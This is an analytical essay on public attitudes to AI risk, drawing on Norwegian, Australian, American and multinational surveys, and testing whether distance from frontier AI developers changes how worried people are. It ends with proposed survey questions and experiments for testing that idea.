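Half of the Norwegian respondents in the SIFO report fear an existential threat from AI, although the abstract calls this a majority. That is twice the share of Australians who told Roy Morgan that AI presented a risk of extinction. The two results are hard to compare because the Norwegian question asked about fear and came straight after a description of other people's fears.

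Many Norwegians who think the AI race is dangerous also want Western democracies to move faster in it. The survey item on Western democracies included the explanation that authoritarian regimes could gain an advantage because they disregard privacy and human rights. At least 22% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and at least 36% of those over 60. The two views are not necessarily contradictory, since someone can dislike a race and still prefer one competitor to win it.

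### An opinion or a reaction?

Most people had probably never thought about superintelligence before Norstat asked them about it. Some of their answers may therefore be what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are made up on the spot and may reflect the question more than the person's views.

Some of the Norwegian respondents knew little about AI. Only 24% said they were familiar to a large extent with the terms "generative AI" and "large language models", and 53% were hardly familiar with them. Among people aged 60 to 80, only 26% said they knew even the term "artificial intelligence" well, but 60% took a side on superintelligence. At least a third of this age group therefore took a side without claiming to know the term AI well.

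When Slettemeås asked about an AI agent that plans holidays and compares hotel prices, 38% chose "neither", almost the same share as for superintelligence. If people had chosen "neither" mainly because they didn't understand superintelligence, far fewer should have chosen it for the holiday agent. Many may have treated both as products they might or might not use, which the wording encouraged.

The description respondents had read presented superintelligence as one of the possibilities that AI can offer, but more of them disliked the idea than liked it. Some of that dislike must have come from views they already held, perhaps a low opinion of the companies. In another question, respondents read that OpenAI had gone from treating AI as an existential threat to pursuing superintelligence for the benefit of science, health and the climate. Only 17% found this new portrayal of AI credible, while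 38% did not and 45% chose "neither".

The differences between age groups also suggest that respondents' answers about superintelligence express a real attitude, though one towards AI in general. People over 60 were much more negative about superintelligence than those under 30, and random answers would not have differed by age. The older group was also more worried about cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance.

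Groups that disagree about almost everything else to do with AI gave similar answers to the question about the race. In every age group, between 61% and 69% thought the race could make AI get out of control, and men and women gave nearly the same answers. Norwegians of all ages may share this view, but the wording may also have encouraged agreement, because linking a "race" to things getting "out of control" partly suggests the answer.

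The 24% is therefore best read as a first reaction, shaped by how people already felt about AI and the companies that make it. To test how firm it is, Norstat could give half of a new sample a description of superintelligence that mentions cures for diseases and the other half one that mentions losing control. If support differed greatly between the halves, people's answers would depend mostly on the description.

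### Young sceptics in 2026

The University of Bergen's yearly survey of attitudes to research is later but covers a much narrower subject. For *Kunnskapsbarometeret 2026* (Behrens, 2026), the polling company Opinion questioned 1,006 adults online on 1–8 July 2026. They came from Norstat's panel, which is closed to volunteers and recruits most of its members by telephone. The fieldwork ended before the AI incidents of that summer became public.

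When asked how using AI in their studies affects students' knowledge, 9% of respondents said it increases their knowledge, 36% said it weakens it, 43% said it does both, and only 8% chose "don't know". Fifty-three percent agreed that universities should give up home exams because students can use AI in them.

Young adults were the most negative, with 50% of people aged 18 to 29 saying AI weakens students' knowledge, compared with 25% of those aged 60 and over. In the SIFO survey, young people had been less worried than older people about almost every danger, including losing skills. They may have changed their minds in the 16 months between the two surveys, which also asked different questions. More likely, they worry less about dangers they have only heard of than about effects they can see among their friends.

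The Norwegians who use chatbots most are the least afraid of an existential threat, but they are also the most likely to think that AI harms learning. This complicates any claim that people stop worrying about AI as they get used to it. The Bergen survey can't show whether opinion of superintelligence has changed since 2025.

### Worried users who trust their universities

By March 2025, 26% of Norwegians used ChatGPT regularly and another 33% had tried it. Half of the population feared an existential threat from AI. Regular use fell with age, from 50% of those aged 18 to 29 to 6% of those aged 60 to 80, while fear rose, so the regular users and the people who feared AI were to some extent different people.

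Many people both use AI and worry about it. Among those aged 18 to 29, 80% had at least tried ChatGPT and 69% were worried about becoming dependent on AI, so at least 49% must fall into both groups. Someone who relies on a tool every day has more reason than most to worry about becoming dependent on it.

In OsloMet's *An out-of-control race*, Slettemeås suggests that people feel they are losing control because AI develops too fast for anyone to tame, and that the media and science fiction reinforce the feeling. The explanation about speed is plausible, but his figures give less support to the one about the media. About half of those aged 15 to 17 followed AI closely in the media, compared with 19% of people over 60, but the teenagers were less fearful. Older people may, however, see different media or films.

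High trust in institutions does not seem to extend to AI. In the Bergen survey, 72% had great trust that universities and colleges provide society with useful knowledge. But in the SIFO survey, only 26% had great trust that the authorities would ensure that AI benefits the whole population, and 39% had little. As for the EU's AI Act, 31% expected it to help solve the problems of AI and 27% expected little from it.

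Slettemeås asked about spreading AI's benefits fairly and offered a middle answer, which 36% chose, while Pew asked about regulating AI effectively. These figures therefore don't show that Norwegians trust their government less on AI than the Australians and Canadians in Pew's survey did. A 2024 survey by Norway's data protection authority, which Slettemeås cites, is closer to Pew's subject and found that 84% wanted the state to regulate AI, but only one in three thought the authorities were able to. Norwegians' worry therefore seems to be partly about whether their government can regulate AI.

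### What experts think Norway could influence

In December 2025 two public bodies, the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) and the national human rights institution (NIM), published four scenarios for a world with superintelligence in 2030. The scenarios differ in who controls it: companies, states, global institutions or nobody (Teknologirådet and NIM, 2025). Experts wrote them to examine how each outcome would affect human rights, so they are not evidence of what the Norwegian public expects.

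They are not forecasts either. Teknologirådet and NIM acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is likely. For the exercise, they assume that China and the United States lead the race and that AI improves until it sets off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems develop ever better ones. Norway's choices therefore can't affect whether superintelligence arrives by 2030, only how the country deals with it.

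If companies are in control, Norway's main decision is what to buy and from whom. The government buys superintelligent services from abroad, which shorten hospital queues and reduce local councils' energy use. But the systems run in foreign data centres, and the companies reveal little about how the systems work and accept no responsibility for errors. The Norwegian state still has a legal duty to protect people's rights but loses much of its ability to do so. Norwegian courts have no jurisdiction over the superintelligence, and the government has to negotiate with the companies for access and information. EU law offers little help because trade pressure from the United States and China has weakened it.

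Norway has more influence in the scenario where states are in control. The government spends part of its oil fund on a national AI company. By 2030, a Norwegian superintelligence helps with budgets, emergency planning and health services, and people abroad regard it as one of the most advanced. New bodies supervise it, but people find its advice increasingly hard to overrule, and many fear that the state uses it for surveillance.

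This second scenario seems optimistic about what money can buy. Norway, which has no frontier developer, would need to have one of the world's best systems in about four years. It would get advanced models and hardware from leading technology companies in exchange for the use of Norwegian data centres. The companies could presumably end those deals, so Norway's superintelligence would still depend on foreign companies. But Norway's money and data centres would give it something to bargain with, which many non-frontier countries lack.

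The Norwegian Board of Technology concludes in its English summary that states probably cannot regulate superintelligence alone and that international rules will be essential. It also warns that a state with its own superintelligence could become too powerful for its citizens to keep in check.

In the SIFO survey, 60% of Norwegians thought the public should help decide the direction of AI development through consultations. In the company scenario, such consultations could affect which services hospitals and councils buy and what they use them for, but they could not slow the race between the United States and China, which two-thirds of respondents thought could make AI get out of control.

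## Does distance from the developers change how people see the risk?

Two-thirds of Norwegians think the AI race between the United States and China could get out of control, though Norway has no part in it. Large majorities in Australia and New Zealand call AI, or technology such as AI, a threat to their country. People far from the developers evidently worry, but they might worry more if the developers were closer.

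The hypothesis is that the farther people live from where companies build advanced AI, the less they feel it concerns them. "Farther" has to mean living in a country without a frontier developer, because in kilometres Mexico City is closer to San Francisco than New York is. "Concern" has to mean perceived risk to oneself or one's own country, since someone can believe that AI endangers humanity and still feel safe at home. The comparison also has to be between similar people:

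distance effect = concern in frontier countries − concern in non-frontier countries, among otherwise similar people

This number is positive if the hypothesis is right and zero if distance doesn't matter. It would be negative if familiarity makes people in leading countries more hopeful, as Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested after the 2021 World Risk Poll.

### What research on other risks predicts

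In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) propose that people measure every kind of distance from themselves, here and now. Under their theory, a woman who expects AI to replace her own department next spring will think of her colleagues and her mortgage, but she may think more abstractly, of "disruption", if she expects it to replace office workers abroad.

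The theory describes how people picture a danger. It doesn't by itself show that they worry less about abstract dangers. The end of civilisation is about as abstract as a danger can be, and it frightens some people a great deal.

Many climate researchers have made that assumption, proposing that people neglect climate change because it seems remote and would act if it felt local. The first claim has some support. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* reports that people are more likely to believe that climate change will harm others than themselves, and that Americans have continued to believe this while communities across their country suffered its effects. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, cites several papers that found little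 evidence that making climate change feel closer is enough on its own to make people act. Many of the favourable findings are only correlations, and people may see climate change as close because they already care about it.

People can also see a more distant danger as greater. *Cross-cultural evidence for temporal pessimism about climate change harm* found, across 110 samples totalling 108,946 people, that respondents consistently expected climate change to do more harm to future generations. People also don't always see a danger as simply near or remote. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a review, describes 36 interviews in North Frisia, on the German coast, in which residents moved between seeing climate change as near and as remote, and sometimes combined the two.

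The research closest to the hypothesis is about how people rate the environment at different distances from home. In *Temporal pessimism and spatial optimism in environmental assessments*, Gifford, Scannell and colleagues (2009) asked 3,232 people in 18 countries to rate the environment locally, nationally and worldwide, both now and in the future. In 15 of the countries, people thought current conditions were better near home than farther away, which psychologists call spatial optimism. Some of this optimism was justified, because it correlated strongly with an expert panel's rating of each country's environment.

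When people looked ahead, they no longer rated home as better off than other places, and in all but one country they expected conditions to get worse. Catastrophic risk from advanced AI lies mostly in the future, so the study's findings about the future are more relevant here, and they give little reason to expect Norwegians or New Zealanders to feel safer than others.

Spatial optimism also differs from the distance hypothesis because it applies to people who live near the developers. If people everywhere think home is safer than abroad, Americans will think so too, even though OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

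Spatial optimism is the expectation that one's own country will fare better than the world as a whole, and people can hold it even about a danger that reaches every country. *Spatial Optimism in Individuals' Future Thinking About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Öner, Szpunar and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers given by 3,356 people in 15 countries between April and June 2020. On average, people expected the pandemic to end sooner, and to infect a smaller share of the population, in their own country than in the world. The difference was largest in countries with few deaths, where such optimism was also most reasonable. Most respondents came from social media or groups of students, and their average age was 28, so they do not represent their countries. Still, the result means that AI's worldwide reach would not by itself stop people from thinking their own country will cope better.

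### Why software may be different

Living far from an AI developer doesn't protect people from its software the way living far from a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor protects them from an accident. A company in California can release a model that people in Oslo and Nairobi use the same day, and the model is as powerful there as it is in California. Harm can even arrive before a release, as in the Medicare breach.

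Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than a reactor is, because carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever people burn the fuel. But the damage still depends on geography, and people on a low-lying island can see that they have more to fear than people on a plateau. With AI, nobody in Wellington can tell from their surroundings whether they are more exposed than people in Seattle.

Living near the developers may still affect how people see the risk in other ways. The developers bring salaries and tax revenue, which could make people nearby more hopeful, but local news about lawsuits and departing researchers could make them more afraid. These effects could cancel each other out.

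People may also judge their distance from AI by whether they use it rather than by where its developers are based. By that measure, most people in rich countries are close. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed nine Western countries, including the United States, and the share of people who said they used AI for personal reasons at least sometimes ranged from 54% to 71%. The US share was therefore at most 17 points higher than that of any other country surveyed.

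Even this kind of closeness isn't consistently associated with worry. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that only 35% of Britons felt AI had profoundly changed their daily lives, compared with an average of 54% across 32 countries. They were also less likely than average to expect AI to replace them in their job within five years (22% against 35%). Yet 62% were nervous about AI products and services, compared with an average of 50%.

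### Sorting countries by developers and by language

The regional figures for 2026 give only limited support to the hypothesis. Ipsos (2026) found that 65% of people in North America, where most frontier developers are based, were nervous about AI products and services, compared with 52% in Asia-Pacific, 50% in Europe and 47% in Latin America. But the North American figure combines the United States with Canada, which has no frontier developers, and Britain's figure is almost as high, at 62%. Ipsos groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries.

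The next table sorts the 32 countries in the 2024 Ipsos survey by both language and whether they have frontier AI developers, so that the two can be separated. Average nervousness in that survey was 50%, the same as in 2026. "English-speaking" means the six countries that Ipsos names. Each group's figure is the simple average of its countries.

| Countries, 2024 | Frontier developers | English-speaking | Nervous (%) | Excited (%) | Excited minus nervous |
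|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | yes | 64 | 34 | −30 |
| Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand | no | yes | 65 | 40 | −25 |
| China | yes | no | 34 | 80 | +46 |
| The other 25 | no | no | 48 | 55 | +7 |

People in countries without frontier AI developers were more nervous than people in countries with them, by 1 point among English-speaking countries (65 against 64) and by 14 points among the rest (48 against 34). This is the opposite of the hypothesis that people closer to the developers are more nervous. The difference between language groups was larger. Among countries without frontier developers, people in the English-speaking ones were 17 points more nervous than people in the others.

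Reclassifying the countries that are hard to place would barely change the results. Britain could count as a frontier country because of Google DeepMind, but Britons are about as nervous as Americans. Singapore could join the English-speaking group because its schools teach in English. Since 56% of people there are nervous, adding it would reduce the language gap from 17 points to 16.

YouGov's survey is a better test of the effect of language because all nine countries are rich and Western. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 31% to 36% expected AI to bring more drawbacks than benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Of those asked about their future careers, 33% to 36% in the English-speaking countries were worried about AI's effect, compared with 21% to 28% in the other five. Among people aged 18 to 29, the ranges were 40% to 49%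 in the English-speaking countries and 23% to 38% in the others.

The same survey also allows the best test of whether distance matters, because Americans, Canadians and Australians share a language and have fairly similar incomes, but only Americans live in a country with frontier developers. In all three countries, and in Britain, between 25% and 28% of people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. Chance would produce gaps of about this size, so if distance affects this general view of AI, the effect is small.

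### Media, income and trust in government

If language predicts opinion better than the presence of developers does, income can be at most part of the reason. It may help explain the hopeful answers that Ipsos gets from poorer countries, but it cannot explain the gap that YouGov found, because that gap was between rich countries.

Shared media is a more promising explanation. People in English-speaking countries watch many of the same films and videos and follow many of the same arguments online. Much of the argument about AI involves current and former employees of American companies. A Canadian who reads their warnings in her own language may feel close to the developers without living near them. If so, distance does affect how people see the risk, but it is better measured by the news they follow than by the country they live in.

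The Danish results don't fit this explanation well. Most Danes read English well, and 42% of them expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, a far larger share than in any of the four English-speaking countries. Perhaps people's attitudes come from news in their first language, or perhaps Danes have more confidence in their institutions. Comparing French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians would be a fairer test, because they have the same national government and are about equally far from the developers. Quebec differs from the rest of Canada in other ways, but much less than Denmark does.

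Trust in government does not explain the pattern in English-speaking countries well. In Pew's 2025 survey, Canadians and Australians were nearly as concerned about AI as Americans, even though far more of them trusted their own country to regulate it.

Trust in companies may explain how people see the risk better than distance from the developers does. Ipsos found that 37% of Britons trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, compared with a survey average of 47%, and that 38% trusted AI not to discriminate, compared with 55%. But low trust in AI companies may be part of a general dislike of AI rather than a cause of it.

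More surveys of the same kind will not show which explanation is right, because only two countries clearly have frontier developers, and they differ in language, income, political system and press freedom. Any of these differences could explain the 30-point gap in nervousness between American and Chinese respondents. The six English-speaking countries have so much else in common that treating them as one case would be more accurate than treating them as six independent ones.

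Two countries with frontier developers are too few to establish much about the effect of distance. The two distance effects average −7.5 points. If the United States and China are treated as a random sample from all possible frontier countries, the margin of error, roughly calculated, is about 80 points either way, which allows for almost any effect, positive or negative. Adding more countries without developers wouldn't help, because there are too few countries with them.

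### American voters as a benchmark

Nearness to the developers does not seem to make Americans take AI more seriously. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before that summer's incidents. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

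A voter who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care a great deal about AI, since the question allowed only two issues. But the results do suggest that whether voters think extinction is likely has little to do with whether they make AI a political priority. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, while only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. This means roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely included AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding alone could produce the difference.

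Few surveys in other countries used wording close enough to allow a comparison with these results. Between a quarter and a third of Australians take extinction from AI seriously, depending on which of two questions they were asked. The American 27% falls in that range, but neither Australian question matches the American one, so the figures don't show which public is more alarmed.

YouGov gave people in all nine countries the same list and asked them to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction. Between 9% and 16% in each country included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. The American figure for robots or AI is within 7 points of every other country's. These AI percentages are lower than Jain's because people had to choose between causes. Someone who thinks AI could well end humanity would leave it out if three other dangers seemed more likely.

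People outside the United States also see other problems as more important than AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. They give only a combined result, which doesn't show whether AI ranked lower in Poland than in the United States.

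### Near harms and near developers

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which warnings about AI would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States through online panels. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18), alongside different messages.

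Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth out of six.

All of these people lived in the country with the most frontier developers, so distance from the developers cannot explain why extinction came last. How close the harm is seems to matter more, and Jain's poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two already most exposed to AI. He argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

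It is less clear that the harm has to be near the person who hears about it. Respondents aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though many must be retired and have grown children. Non-parents ranked messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about extinction, though few Americans have seen such a weapon used. People may respond to harms they can picture. Most have seen photographs of Hiroshima, but it is hard to picture what a superintelligent system would do.

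The method has limits too. Picking the best and worst of four messages only ranks them, so a message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people. Each theme had only three messages, and one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme. It is also easier to say that a message would make you sign a petition than to sign it. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise the public, and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations of why talk of extinction fails.

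If people's responses depend on how close the harm is to them, a Norwegian translator who is losing work should respond much as an American one does. The message test included only Americans, so it cannot confirm this.

### A question that would test the hypothesis

*Emotional reactions to climate change* measured how far people in France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom agreed that the impacts of climate change were "mostly going to be felt in other countries". Pollsters could ask the same question about AI. But agreement might reflect only a general belief that their own country is safer, and some people agree with any statement.

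A pair of ratings would avoid both problems. Pollsters would ask Canadians and Americans, in random order:

- In the next 20 years, how much harm do you think advanced AI will do to people in Canada?
- In the next 20 years, how much harm do you think advanced AI will do to people in the United States?

Answers would run from 0 (none) to 10 (catastrophic). For each public, the pollster would subtract the average rating for Canada from the average for the United States. If people think that being far from the developers protects a country, both publics should give the United States the higher rating. If they merely think home is safer, Canadians will expect more harm in the United States and Americans will expect more in Canada. The two beliefs can then be calculated separately:

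protection from distance = (Canadian gap + American gap) ÷ 2

home optimism = (Canadian gap − American gap) ÷ 2

In an invented example, Canadians rate expected harm at 6.0 for the United States and 5.2 for Canada, while Americans rate it at 6.1 and 5.9. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.2. Home optimism widens the Canadian gap and narrows the American one, so belief in protection from distance accounts for 0.5 points and home optimism for 0.3. A tendency to give high ratings to everything would cancel out. The calculation assumes that both publics hold each belief equally strongly, and Canadians might expect more harm in the United States because of its politics rather than its AI companies. Asking the same questions in South Korea and China would show whether the result holds for another pair of neighbours.

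These ratings would measure what people believe about distance, but an experiment is needed to find out whether a nearby developer makes them more concerned. Half of a Canadian sample would read that a company in Toronto is training an AI system more capable than any in use today, and the other half would read the same sentence with San Francisco instead. Everyone would then say how concerned they were about harm to people in Canada. Because people would be assigned to a version at random, the two halves would be similar in language, income, news habits and trust in government. With 2,000 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 3 points.

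The same experiment could vary the harm, with half of each group reading about lost jobs and half about humans losing control of the system. That would show whether distance from the developer or the kind of harm has the larger effect. *Attitudes to public spending on environmental risk reduction* (2019) similarly used a survey experiment to separate distance in space from distance in time for climate change and air pollution.

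Canadian law would bind the company in Toronto, so its closeness might still reassure some people. Asking everyone afterwards whether Canada's government could stop the company would help separate that reassurance from the effect of distance.
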